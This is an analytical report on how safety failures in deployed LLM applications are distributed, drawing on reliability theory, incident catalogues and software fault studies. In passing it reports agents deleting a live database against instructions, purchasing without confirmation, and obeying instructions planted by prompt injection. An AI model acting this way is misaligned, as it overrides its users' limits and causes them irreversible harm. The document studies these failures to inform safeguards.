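# How safety failures in deployed LLM applications are distributed: concentrated or heavy-tailed

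## What it means for failures to be concentrated or heavy-tailed

An LLM application is a product that uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text, to answer users or act for them. The application includes the model's prompts, tools, data and permissions. Examples are customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and programs that sort email. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes harmful failures in three such applications. A New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice, an OpenAI assistant made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a Replit coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. How such failures are distributed matters to developers because it limits what a short list of safeguards can achieve.

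Suppose two teams are building the same kind of product. One believes that five safeguards, such as narrow permissions and a confirmation step before payments, will remove most of the harm. The other expects unexpected failures to keep appearing, with each fix preventing less harm than the one before. The first team can cite the security non-profit OWASP (2026), which lists only ten risks for LLM applications, drawing on thousands of recorded incidents. The second can cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose glossary defines "open-ended domains" as settings with so many possible scenarios that developers usually cannot foresee or test every use. The teams disagree partly about facts and partly because they are thinking of different quantities.

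### What can fail, and what counts as a safety failure

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, into something people can use. A failure can start in any of these parts, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a fairly complete list of causes. Training can go wrong, for instance when user feedback rewards flattery. The system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation) and the scaffolding (the code that carries text between the model, the user and the tools) can also go wrong. The user's request may be ambiguous. Retrieved information may be missing, false or planted by an attacker. Tools may break, or may give the model more power than the task needs. In one case,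 a model with remote access to a user's computer changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

That last case involved an agent, an LLM application in which the model chooses tool calls and acts on the results. Agents are especially exposed to prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. OWASP uses the term more broadly, for any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, so its counts and rankings cover more than planted instructions. Developers look for all these weaknesses by red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail before or during its use.

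A safety failure differs from a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a formatting error with the deletion of files. A benchmark that records only success or failure counts each as one failed task. A wrong answer becomes a safety problem when a person or another program relies on it and harm results. An agent can also expose private data while completing its task correctly. Safety failures are therefore not just the worst wrong answers, and lowering the error rate may not reduce harm proportionately.

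An incident here means a reported event in which an AI system caused harm or an attacker reached a goal through it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near misses. The paper also lists as an open problem whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. A catalogue that records a chatbot's thousand identical mistakes as one incident will make common causes look rarer than they are.

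### Four distributions

The simplest way to measure concentration is to sort a year's incidents by root cause, the condition that a study names as the reason for an incident, and see whether a few causes account for most of them. If so, the developer keeps meeting the same failures, and a few fixes will stop most of them. Each cause's share depends on how the study assigns incidents that have several causes. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain. When a planted web page makes an agent leak data, for example, the page is one cause and the missing check on inputs is another. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt reported agent incidents to test their causes, assigns each incident to the cause closest to the agent's decision.

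The distribution of harm over incidents ranks events by damage, in money, exposed records or injuries, regardless of cause. "Heavy-tailed" is used here in its strict sense, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution, so a single event can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Rabanser and colleagues compute an agent's risk as the probability that it violates a constraint multiplied by the expected severity when it does. They keep this number out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their severity scale has three values, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which may be enough for comparing agents on a benchmark but cannot show a heavy tail, because the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest.

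The distribution of failure probability over inputs shows whether the same requests fail repeatedly. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A product that fails on 10% of attempts might always fail on a tenth of requests and never on the rest, or it might fail one time in ten on every request. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish these cases with a consistency score, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate over repeated runs. The score is 1 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. The developer can collect the bad requests and fix them only in the first case.

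The last distribution is of new failure modes over time. A failure mode is a kind of failure with its own cause, so fixing one may not fix the others. A discovery curve plots the number of distinct modes found against the effort spent looking. A curve that levels off suggests the search is nearly complete, and statisticians can estimate how many modes are still undiscovered. A curve that keeps climbing supports the team that expects endless surprises, but only if the new modes also do appreciable harm.

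### One product, two answers

A product can look concentrated on one of these distributions and heavy-tailed on another. The following invented figures describe a travel-booking agent whose 100 incidents in a year cost $1 million in total.

| Cause | Incidents | Total cost | Costliest incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents refund terms | 46 | $46,000 | $3,000 |
| Changes the wrong booking | 27 | $54,000 | $8,000 |
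| Obeys instructions hidden in an email | 15 | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| Shows one customer another's data | 6 | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| Deletes the live booking database | 1 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Five other causes, one incident each | 5 | $100,000 | $20,000 |

The incidents are strongly concentrated by cause, with three of the ten causes accounting for 88 of the 100 incidents. Those 88 incidents cost $160,000, or 16% of the total, while one deletion cost more than all the other incidents combined. This is the pattern one would expect if losses were heavy-tailed, though 100 incidents are too few to prove that they are. A team that counts complaints would get the opposite impression of the year from a team that tracks losses.

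The top-k share measures concentration as the fraction of all incidents or harm that falls under the k largest causes. Here, the top-3 share of incidents is 88%. The ranked cumulative curve plots this share for every k. For incidents, it is 46%, 73%, 88% and 94% for the first four values of k, then rises by one percentage point per cause. The Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe income inequality, is nearly the same, but it starts from the smallest item and puts the share of the population on the horizontal axis. Equal shares give a straight diagonal, and the further the curve sags below it, the greater the concentration.

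When the ten causes are ranked by cost, the first accounts for 70% of the total and the first three for 81%. Harm is therefore also concentrated in a few causes, but the ranking differs from the one by frequency. The most costly cause had produced only one incident, so a developer who ranked causes by frequency would have put it in joint last place the day after that incident.

### Why a heavy tail can also be concentrated

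For amounts such as losses, "concentrated" and "heavy-tailed" go together, although people often use them as opposites. The heavier the tail, the more of the total comes from a few items. Under an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, the costliest 1% of incidents account for about 6% of the total cost. Under the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution that corresponds to the 80:20 rule, they account for about 53%. A single number, the tail exponent, determines how heavy a Pareto distribution's tail is.

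Developers prevent further incidents by fixing their causes. When a handful of incidents produce enormous losses, a few fixes will be enough only if those incidents share causes or if one practice would have stopped them all.

Something similar is true of causes, where the many rare failure modes that remain after the common ones are usually called the long tail. Suppose there are 1,000 causes and each one's frequency is proportional to one divided by its rank, so that the tenth most common cause occurs a tenth as often as the most common. The top 200 causes (20%) then account for 79% of incidents, almost exactly matching the 80:20 rule, and the top five account for 31%. If there were only 17 causes, distributed the same way, the top five would account for 66%. A Lorenz curve measures concentration by the proportion of causes, but a development team can make only a limited number of fixes,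 and a small share of a long list can still be hundreds of causes.

The two teams therefore disagree about what remains after they have fixed the large items. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with two scenarios for self-driving cars. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles before any fixes, and testing covers a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, testers see about 1% of the kinds, and fixing all of those only raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

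In a blog post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a heavy tail of surprises could make a simple routine of driving, failing and fixing ineffective. In the second world of his example, every surprise is equally rare, so there is no head of common failures. Real products presumably have both common and rare failures, and the open question is how the harm divides between them.

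*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) offers a way for both teams to be right. It proves that if a domain keeps producing failures that no earlier fix covers, then no finite list of fixes can cover every failure mode in it. But a particular deployment, with a fixed set of tasks, tools, users, data sources and rules, may have a small catalogue of recurring failures. The proof is limited because it concerns coverage of every mode, and the paper notes that an infinite uncovered tail can carry very little total weight. The claim about deployments relies on an unmeasured assumption that each one's catalogue is finite or nearly so. The paper is also about errors in general, not harm. The distinction between a domain and a deployment is still useful, because adding a tool or a new group of users changes the deployment and can introduce failures missing from a catalogue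 that had seemed complete.

### The sum that measures a set of safeguards

All of this can be reduced to one calculation. Let cause i carry a share hᵢ of the total harm, and let a set of design practices (choices about how an application is built, such as limiting permissions) remove a fraction rᵢ of the harm from that cause. The set then removes

h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + h₃r₃ + …

of the total, and whatever it leaves is the residual risk. The claim that five safeguards suffice means that some set of five makes this sum large.

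Suppose the booking agent's developer makes three separate fixes, each of which removes 90% of the harm from one of the three most frequent causes. If the fixes prevent incidents in the same proportion, incidents fall by 79%, but total harm falls by only about 14% (0.9 × 0.16). Now suppose the developer instead limits the agent's permissions, so that it cannot delete the database and needs approval for unusual changes. If this single practice removes 90% of the harm from deletions and half the harm from wrong bookings and from hidden instructions, total harm falls by about 69% (0.63 + 0.027 + 0.03).

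Combining the two sets gives less than 83% because the permission limit stops some wrong bookings that the dedicated fix would have stopped anyway. If each safeguard catches its usual fraction of whatever reaches it, the combined figure is about 78%. The fractions rᵢ therefore describe the whole set of safeguards, and adding up results from safeguards tested one at a time will usually overstate their combined effect. Arbuzov and colleagues use a similar sum, with shares of errors in place of harm, and count only the best available fix for each failure mode.

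Diminishing returns means that the next practice adds less to the sum. A developer who always picks the most effective remaining practice will nearly always see this, so seeing it is not very informative. It is more useful to know how fast the additions shrink and how much harm remains once they are small. The additions also depend on the order of the fixes. A developer who works through the booking agent's causes by frequency removes 4 or 5 percentage points of the harm with each of the first three fixes, and would then remove 63 with the database fix if it came next. The sum also includes failures that have not happened yet, whose shares are unknown and cannot be estimated from the past year's table.

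### How category size changes the apparent concentration

Top-k shares depend on how finely the causes are divided. Wang and colleagues sorted 199 agent incidents into nine root causes, and the three largest account for 136 incidents, or 68%. They also sorted the same incidents by both root cause and setting, which produced 38 classes. Prompt injection against coding agents and prompt injection against web-browsing agents, for example, became separate classes. With this division, the three largest classes account for 69 incidents, or 35%, and 14 classes have one incident each.

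Very broad labels can produce almost any degree of concentration. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that two error types cover 86% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. One of the two is AssertionError, which Python raises when a check fails. In a test suite, that usually means the program ran but produced the wrong result, which can happen for many reasons and has no single fix. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore distinguish the observed failures, the labels researchers give them, the underlying failure modes, and the interventions that might help.

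The harm-removed sum is less sensitive to this problem. Merging two causes adds their shares, but it also averages the fractions that a safeguard removes, so the product stays the same. If we count incidents instead of harm, the largest root cause in Wang and colleagues' data, instructions from an untrusted source, covers 82 of the 199 incidents (41%). A perfect defence that works only for coding agents would stop 27 of those 82, or a third. That is 14% of all incidents, the same result as treating those 27 as a separate class and stopping all of them. The low fraction removed corrects for the large share of a broad category, provided that the fraction is measured on the whole category and not just on its easiest part.

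If an incident count measures the wrong thing, changing the categories won't fix it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, uses OWASP's categories for agents to index incidents by mechanism, and warns against reading them as a severity score. In Wang and colleagues' collection, prompt injection accounts for 41% of all incidents but only 2 of the 72 that caused harm in actual use, since most of the other prompt injection incidents are demonstrations by researchers. Practitioners also rank prompt injection first on OWASP's list, though it would fall outside the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that teams already work hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach the public record. If so, the low count may partly reflect working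 safeguards, and a developer who dropped them because the count was low would see it rise.

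## What statistical theory predicts about returns on safety effort

A software engineering theory from the 1990s describes how much reliability a team gains by testing a program and fixing the faults it finds. The theory requires only a list of failure modes and a rate for each, so it applies to LLM applications as well as to operating systems. It predicts that the return on further testing depends mostly on how many rare failure modes a product has for each common one.

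### How testing and fixing reduce risk

Let a session be one conversation or task, and say that a failure mode has rate p if it causes a failure in a fraction p of sessions. The developer fixes each mode the first time it appears. A mode stays hidden through t sessions with probability (1 − p)^t, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pt), where e is about 2.718. If it stays hidden, it goes on causing failures at rate p. If it has appeared, it causes no more. Summing over all the modes gives the expected residual risk per session:

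R(t) = Σ p e^(−pt)

After a million sessions, the developer has almost certainly found any failure mode that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. Allowing for the small chance that it was missed, such a mode contributes about one expected failure per 2.2 billion sessions. A mode that occurs once in 100 million sessions has almost certainly been missed, but it is too rare to matter much yet. After t sessions, a mode that occurs at rate p contributes p e^(−pt) expected failures per session. This is largest when p = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), so after a million sessions the largest expected contribution comes from a mode that occurs once in a million sessions.

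Since no mode can contribute more than 1/(et), N modes cannot contribute more than N/(et). *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives this bound. For 100 failure modes and a million sessions, it is 100/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about one failure in 27,000 sessions. To guarantee at most one failure in a million sessions, a developer with the same 100 modes would need about 37 million sessions of testing and fixing.

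The bound holds whatever the individual rates are, and a developer can calculate it before testing starts, given an estimate of N. For conventional software, engineers estimate the number of faults from its lines of code. An LLM application has no obvious equivalent measure, because many of its failure modes come from the model and from what users type.

The bound also describes an average. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, calculated the chance that a program, after a period of testing and fixing, will run equally long without failing. The chance is at least 75% with one initial fault and at least 24% with five, but with 100 the guaranteed minimum is practically zero. When there are many faults, a long test therefore gives little assurance that the next period will be failure-free, even though it still limits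 the average failure rate.

### When rare modes outnumber common ones

The bound uses the worst case for every mode. For a more realistic mixture, suppose that the number of modes with rates near p grows in proportion to p^(−1−a) as p gets smaller. The exponent a measures how quickly modes become more numerous as their rates fall. When a is 0, there are as many modes with rates between one in a million and one in 100,000 as there are between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. When a is 0.5, each tenfold drop in rate brings about three times as many modes.

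Replacing the sum by an integral gives

R(t) ∝ ∫ p · p^(−1−a) e^(−pt) dp = ∫ p^(−a) e^(−pt) dp

Substituting u = pt moves the effort t outside the integral as a factor t^(a−1), and the remaining integral is a constant if a is below 1. Residual risk therefore falls as t^(a−1) when a is at least 0 and below 1, which is 1/t when a is 0.

| a | Modes gained per tenfold drop in rate | Risk left after 100 times the effort | Effort needed to cut risk tenfold |
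|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same number | 1% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 10% | 100 times |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times as many | 63% | 10 billion times |

A hundredfold increase in effort cuts risk a hundredfold at a = 0 but only tenfold at a = 0.5. Even at a = 0, each additional test session reduces risk by less than the one before. If the failure rate is one in 1,000 sessions after 10,000 sessions of testing, the next 10,000 halve it, and halving it again takes another 20,000.

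At a = 1, a mode's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Every tenfold band of rates carries the same total risk, and each tenfold increase in effort removes only one band. In any real product the pattern must stop at some rarest mode, because infinitely many bands would add up to infinite risk. If the number of modes N is finite, the N/(et) bound still holds, but N may be so large that the bound is useless at any feasible t.

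There is a theoretical argument for a = 0. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, used methods from statistical physics to argue that the failure rate of a large program after t tests is close to k/t, where k is a constant. The rule matched experience with large systems, in which reaching a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours takes at least 10,000 hours of testing. But the derivation assumes that a program has had many more tests than it had bugs at the start. That assumption is safe for an operating system but may fail for an LLM application, where the number of failure modes could exceed the number of sessions anyone has reviewed.

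The best early data come from the engineer Edward Adams's 1980s analysis of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Brady and colleagues interpret those data as showing that *a* is about 0.5 among the more frequent bugs and about 0 among the rarer ones. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) also uses the *a* = 0 pattern, in which each fault's failure rate is a fixed fraction of the previous fault's, and cites a NASA study as support.

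Others describe Adams's data with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, report an earlier finding that this distribution fits the data better than a power law does. They suggest it might arise because a program reaches a piece of code only after taking a series of branches. The chance of reaching that code is therefore a product of many probabilities, and such products tend towards a log-normal distribution. They also measured how often each block of code ran in a European Space Agency antenna program of over 10,000 lines, and the results were close to log-normal but deviated in the tails.

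The two descriptions are more similar than they appear. Under a log-normal distribution, a is positive for common faults, falls to 0 at the middle of the bell curve and is negative for rarer faults. Returns would then start poor and improve as testing reached rarer faults. The log-normal assumption also makes the bound two or three times tighter, given the spreads found in real operating systems. For the 100 modes and a million sessions, a typical spread gives a bound of one failure in about 75,000 sessions.

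Failures in LLM applications may also need several conditions at once, such as an unusual request, a particular state of the tools and an unlucky choice of words. That would be a reason to expect something like a log-normal distribution, but nobody knows whether the number of such combinations starts to fall at a failure rate that a developer could reach by testing.

### Perfect fixes, unchanged use and no adversary

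All these results assume that a fix removes its failure mode completely. Bishop and Bloomfield relax this assumption by letting a fault cause d failures before anyone corrects it, which raises the bound to Nd/(et). Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* mentions Adams's report that IBM fixed operating-system bugs the eighth time users reported them. With d = 8, the bound for 100 modes and a million sessions rises from one failure in 27,000 sessions to one in 3,400.

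A fix that only partly works is worse than a late one. Suppose the developer responds to each failure by adding a line to the prompt that prevents 90% of the failures from that mode, then treats the matter as closed. However long testing continues, risk can never fall below 10% of its starting level, so an application that began with one failure in 100 sessions could never do better than one in 1,000. Some recent fixes to self-driving cars also failed. According to *Weekly News*, a newsletter on self-driving car safety, each of Waymo's recalls followed a quick fix that hadn't worked, and the latest came after its robotaxis repeatedly sped into motorway construction zones.

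The theory also assumes that people keep using the product in the same way, so that each failure mode keeps its rate. Brady and colleagues point out that testing leaves as many bugs in place as the tests allow, and that these bugs can cause failures when use changes. They describe a familiar experience in software companies, where one team tests a program until it seems reliable and a second team then quickly finds important bugs. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, offer a way to adjust a related bound when tests and real use differ. The assumption of stable rates is hard to rely on for LLM applications, because a developer may change the model, the prompt or the tools every few weeks. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that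 every software update and every change in a car's surroundings could invalidate past experience.

The third assumption, that no one is trying to make the product fail, does not hold for prompt injection. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would appear on average once in a billion hours. The system then fails about once in 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find a bug to exploit. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about one in 1,000. Having many rare failure modes therefore favours the attacker, who needs only one. An attacker who finds one can also use it every day, so its earlier rate no longer predicts how often it will occur.

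R(t) counts failures regardless of how much harm they do. Multiplying each term by the average cost of a failure gives the expected loss, and the upper limit on a mode's contribution becomes its cost per failure divided by et. After a million sessions, an undiscovered mode that costs $1,000 per failure contributes at most 0.04 cents per session to the expected loss. One that costs $700,000, like the deletion of the booking agent's database, can contribute up to 26 cents. Testing finds the most frequent modes first, so it gives no special protection against rare and very expensive ones.

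### Estimating what testing has missed

A developer can estimate the residual risk from the failures already recorded, without knowing a. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of modes seen exactly once by the number of recorded failures. If a team has sorted 1,000 failures into modes and 30 of the modes occurred only once, that chance is about 3%. Dividing by the number of sessions instead gives the risk per session from modes not yet seen.

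The method works because a failure mode with rate p turns up exactly once in n observations with probability about np e^(−pn). Summing over the modes and dividing by n gives Σ p e^(−pn), the formula for residual risk. The team has to keep counting repeat failures, so the estimate suits a product version that isn't changing.

*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) gives an error margin that holds for any distribution of rates, however heavy its tail. Because it is so general, the margin is wide. With 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, it is 16 percentage points either way, so the team in the example could be sure only that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 19%. With 100,000 observations, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points.

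The Chao1 estimator, which ecologists use to count species, can also estimate the total number of failure modes. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of modes already seen, where f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. A team that has found 60 modes, 30 of them once and 10 of them twice, would estimate 45 unseen modes and a total of 105. This is a lower bound, because modes much rarer than those in the sample barely affect either count. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a version of the estimator in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search had missed. They stress that the estimate covers only what their own sampling process could still find.

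Böhme (2018) brought these methods to software testing in *STADS*, short for "software testing as discovery of species". The paper compares a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many automatically generated inputs, to an ecologist collecting insects. Each input is an individual, and the behaviour it triggers, such as a path through the code or a crash, is its species. When the fuzzer has found no vulnerability, the chance that the next input reveals a new species measures the residual risk.

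Böhme tested the estimates by running AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on six security-critical open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias, and both bias and precision improved as the number of inputs grew. This was not guaranteed, because AFL chooses new inputs based on what earlier ones found, while the statistics assume independent draws. The result still applies only to the inputs that AFL would generate. Customers and attackers draw from different distributions, so a low discovery probability for a test team that keeps trying similar prompts would be little evidence of a low one for customers or attackers.

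The discovery curve contains the same information. While a team watches a fixed product, new modes appear at rate R(t), the total rate of the modes not yet seen. If R(t) falls as k/t, the number of modes found grows as k times the logarithm of t, and each tenfold increase in effort finds the same number of new modes. If R(t) instead falls as t^(a-1), with a between 0 and 1, the number of modes found grows as t^a. Linguists call this pattern Heaps' law when it describes the number of different words in a growing body of text, where the exponent is roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Both curves flatten but never stop rising, so a developer cannot tell from the flattening alone which one applies.

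### The case for a small catalogue

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the relationship to be logarithmic. They prove that no finite list of fixes covers an open-ended domain, but acknowledge that this is true almost by definition. The proof does not establish that any real domain keeps producing failures that earlier fixes miss. Their work on fixed deployments, which they call patches, is more useful. A patch has set tasks, users, rules, data formats, standards for judging answers and workflow length, all over a limited period. For example, reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different patch from reviewing contracts from several.

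Within a patch, they postulate that the number of distinct failure modes found after T observed failures is at most

A + σ ln T

until it reaches the size of the patch's whole catalogue. A is a starting constant and σ sets how fast new modes appear. Note that T counts failures, not sessions. Turned around, the formula gives the number of failures a team must observe before it can have found a given number of modes. At their planning value of σ = 1.85, five more modes need about 15 times as many observed failures, and ten more need about 220 times as many. These multiples assume that real discovery runs close to the upper limit. If it runs below, the cost is higher still at first, and the formula no longer predicts how it grows.

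They then estimate how many fixes a team needs by assuming that the m most common modes out of C account for approximately ln m / ln C of the failures. With a catalogue of 17 modes, the top five would cover 57% and the top ten 81%, so removing 80% of errors would take 10 fixes. With a catalogue of 1,000 modes, it would take 251. Their advice to plan for about 50 fixes per domain therefore depends on the catalogue being small.

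According to the paper, a team may need fewer tools than the formula suggests, because one tool can deal with several categories at once. A Python interpreter, for instance, removes calculation mistakes from arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and date problems. But the paper also notes that the formula applies to each difficult decision separately. When one output depends on getting many such decisions right, as with an agent that takes dozens of consequential steps, the required list grows towards the full catalogue.

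The value of σ comes from three collections of model errors. ErrorAtlas sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets, MWPES-300K contains errors on mathematical word problems, and the third comes from the HumanEval programming exercises. For each collection, Arbuzov and colleagues set A to zero and divided its number of categories by the logarithm of its number of failures.

| Collection | Observed failures | Categories | σ |
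|---|---|---|---|
| ErrorAtlas | at least about 10,000 | 17 | 1.85 |
| HumanEval | similar | 8–12 | 0.87–1.30 |
| MWPES-300K | about 300,000 | 15–20 | 1.2–1.6 |

These are mostly errors of accuracy, such as a wrong sum or a program that fails its tests, which are easy to catalogue because they can be checked against a known answer. Leaks of private data and unauthorised purchases can't be checked this way and may follow a different pattern. Arbuzov and colleagues say they have not tested the idea on agents, whose catalogue could grow faster than logarithmically.

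The number of categories also depends on who draws them up. Researchers prefer short lists, and most published ones have between 8 and 20 entries whether they cover ten thousand failures or several hundred thousand. Wang and colleagues sorted 199 agent incidents in two ways. The same calculation gives σ = 1.7 for their nine root causes, so finding five more modes would require 19 times as many incidents. For their 38 finer classes, σ is 7.2, and finding five more would require only twice as many. Fourteen of the 38 classes contain a single incident, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident belongs to a new class is about 7%. This figure is only a rough guide because the incidents are far from a random sample, but a catalogue with a 7% chance of a new class is not close to complete.

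Even if the categories are right, one total per collection cannot establish the shape of a discovery curve. Heaps' law, with an exponent of about 0.31, fits the ErrorAtlas figures as well as the logarithm does. Under Heaps' law, finding five more modes would take 2.3 times as many failures, compared with 15 times under the logarithm. Arbuzov and colleagues call the logarithm a postulate, give the Heaps version as an alternative, and note that no one has published a discovery curve for any collection of LLM errors.

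A company with a few thousand labelled failures from one product could make the missing measurement with little effort, by drawing random subsets of different sizes and counting the failure modes in each. If the count rises linearly with the logarithm of subset size, the postulate holds for that product over that range of sizes. If the logarithm of the count rises linearly with the logarithm of subset size, Heaps' law is the better description.

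The choice between the two laws makes little difference for the most common failures. If we take the 17 ErrorAtlas categories at face value, the chance that the next failure falls outside them is about one in 5,400 under the logarithmic law and one in 1,900 under Heaps' law. Under both laws, the categories cover more than 99.9% of errors by number. This is good evidence that a short list describes most failures, but much weaker evidence for a claim about safety, because even one failure in 2,000 may do serious harm.

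### Koopman's ceiling

Koopman's (2018) argument about self-driving cars goes further than the proof about finite lists, because in its bad case the uncovered modes account for nearly all the risk. The formula for R(t) reproduces both of its scenarios. With 100 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and fixing reduces the expected rate to one surprise per 22 billion miles, but with 100,000 kinds the rate stays at about one per million miles.

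The ceiling is really a very long plateau, because each of the 100,000 kinds appears only once in 100 billion miles. The risk would barely fall until testing approached that distance, and would then fall quickly. No company will drive that far, so in practice the ceiling holds. A power law with a value of a below 1 has no such plateau, since some modes are always common enough to find next. Koopman's conclusion therefore holds only if a is close to 1 or above, or if there is a large group of modes that are all too rare to find.

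Whether real roads are like this is an empirical question, and the slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" as a description of the world. The original position paper was a theoretical warning, and the scenarios are illustrations that use round numbers and assume surprises are independent. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) consider a more hopeful strategy, in which a company watches for near misses and responds before a similar event causes a loss. They caution that anyone relying on this strategy must account for the possibility that several unusual conditions set off failures together.

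A team can find out which scenario it is in long before the plateau ends. In the bad scenario, a billion miles would produce about 1,000 surprises. If the testers recorded these without fixing them, about 990 kinds would appear once and about five would appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate would put the chance that the next surprise is new at 99%. Chao1 would estimate about 98,000 unseen kinds, which is very close to the true number, but an estimate based on five repeats could easily be off by half. In the good scenario, nearly every kind would have appeared several times, and both estimates would be close to zero.

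The same check should work for an LLM application if its tests resemble its use. A tool that extracts dates from a company's standard contracts is probably close to the good scenario, and an assistant that browses the web for anyone who asks is probably closer to the bad one. If most of the failures in a team's log are still the only ones of their kind, more testing and patching will help little.

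Koopman's response to the ceiling is to stop trying to solve every rare case separately. In the 2018 blog post on the ceiling, Koopman called for cars that can detect a surprise and stay safe. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, recommends that cars call on a remote human for help. Unlike a fix, such a measure reduces the risk from modes that nobody has seen yet. If a safeguard halves the harm from every mode, it immediately halves R(t). Testing would take twice the effort to achieve the same reduction at a = 0, four times at a = 0.5 and about 1,000 times at a = 0.9. A general safeguard is therefore worth more relative to another round of testing when the tail is heavier.

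Few safeguards are that general, and those that are can fail too. The same slides describe a January 2026 incident in Austin in which a robotaxi passed a school bus stopped with its red lights on. Koopman classes it as triggered by the remote assistant.

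## How defects are distributed in conventional software

The "80/20 rule" of software can mean that a few files contain most of the defects, or that a few defects cause most of the failures. In computer security, it usually means that attackers exploit only a few of the known vulnerabilities. People often cite evidence for one of these claims to support another, but each can be true without the others. They also call for different work: inspecting those files, fixing those defects or patching those vulnerabilities.

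A defect, also called a fault or a bug, is a mistake in a program. A failure is the wrong behaviour that results when the program runs on an input that triggers the defect. One defect can cause thousands of failures or none.

### Few files hold most defects

The best-known evidence comes from a study of an Ericsson telephone switching system, published in 2000. Fenton and Ohlsson counted the faults in each module (a separately maintained unit of code) in two successive releases. In *Software Metrics*, Fenton summarised the result as a 20–60 rule for faults found before release (20% of the modules contain 60% of the faults) and a 20–80 rule for faults found in operation.

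Two later teams repeated the study at the same company. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) covers three projects for consumer products. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) covers five releases of software for mobile switching centres. The three studies together cover about 32,000 faults.

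| System | Pre-release faults in the worst 20% of modules | Share of code in those modules | Post-release faults in the worst 10% of modules | What counted as post-release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching system, 2 releases | 60% | 30% | 80–100% | Site tests and first year of use |
| Consumer products, 3 projects | 63–70% | 25–39% | 59–74% | Site tests and first months of use |
| Mobile switching, 5 releases | 63–80% | 23–32% | 39–62% | Site tests only |

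Before release, the worst fifth of modules held 60% to 80% of the faults, so 80% is not typical. These modules made up only 23% to 39% of the code, so they were not just the biggest ones. The remaining faults were widely scattered. In the mobile switching software, modules making up 22% to 43% of the code held 80% of the post-release faults, but the modules holding all of them made up 50% to 92%.

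The researchers also ranked the modules in hindsight, when they already knew where the faults were. A developer has to pick out the worst modules in advance, and the studies' findings conflict on whether test results help. In the original study, 93% of the pre-release faults in one release and 77% in the other were in modules that had no faults after release, so the modules that looked worst in testing mostly had no faults in use. In the two replications, the corresponding figures ran from 2% to 36%, so modules that looked bad in testing tended to have faults after release too. Galinac Grbac and colleagues suspect that differences in testing effort explain the conflict, but neither earlier study had data on effort.

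Walkinshaw and Minku (2018), in *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?*, tested the 80/20 rule on 100 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. They identified defect fixes from the notes that programmers attach to each change, and checked 500 of these notes by hand. In the median project, the most frequently fixed 20% of files accounted for 78% of the fixes, close to the 80% that the rule predicts. A power law plausibly described the distribution of fixes in only 66 projects, so the 80/20 rule applies more generally than the power law that people often use to explain it.

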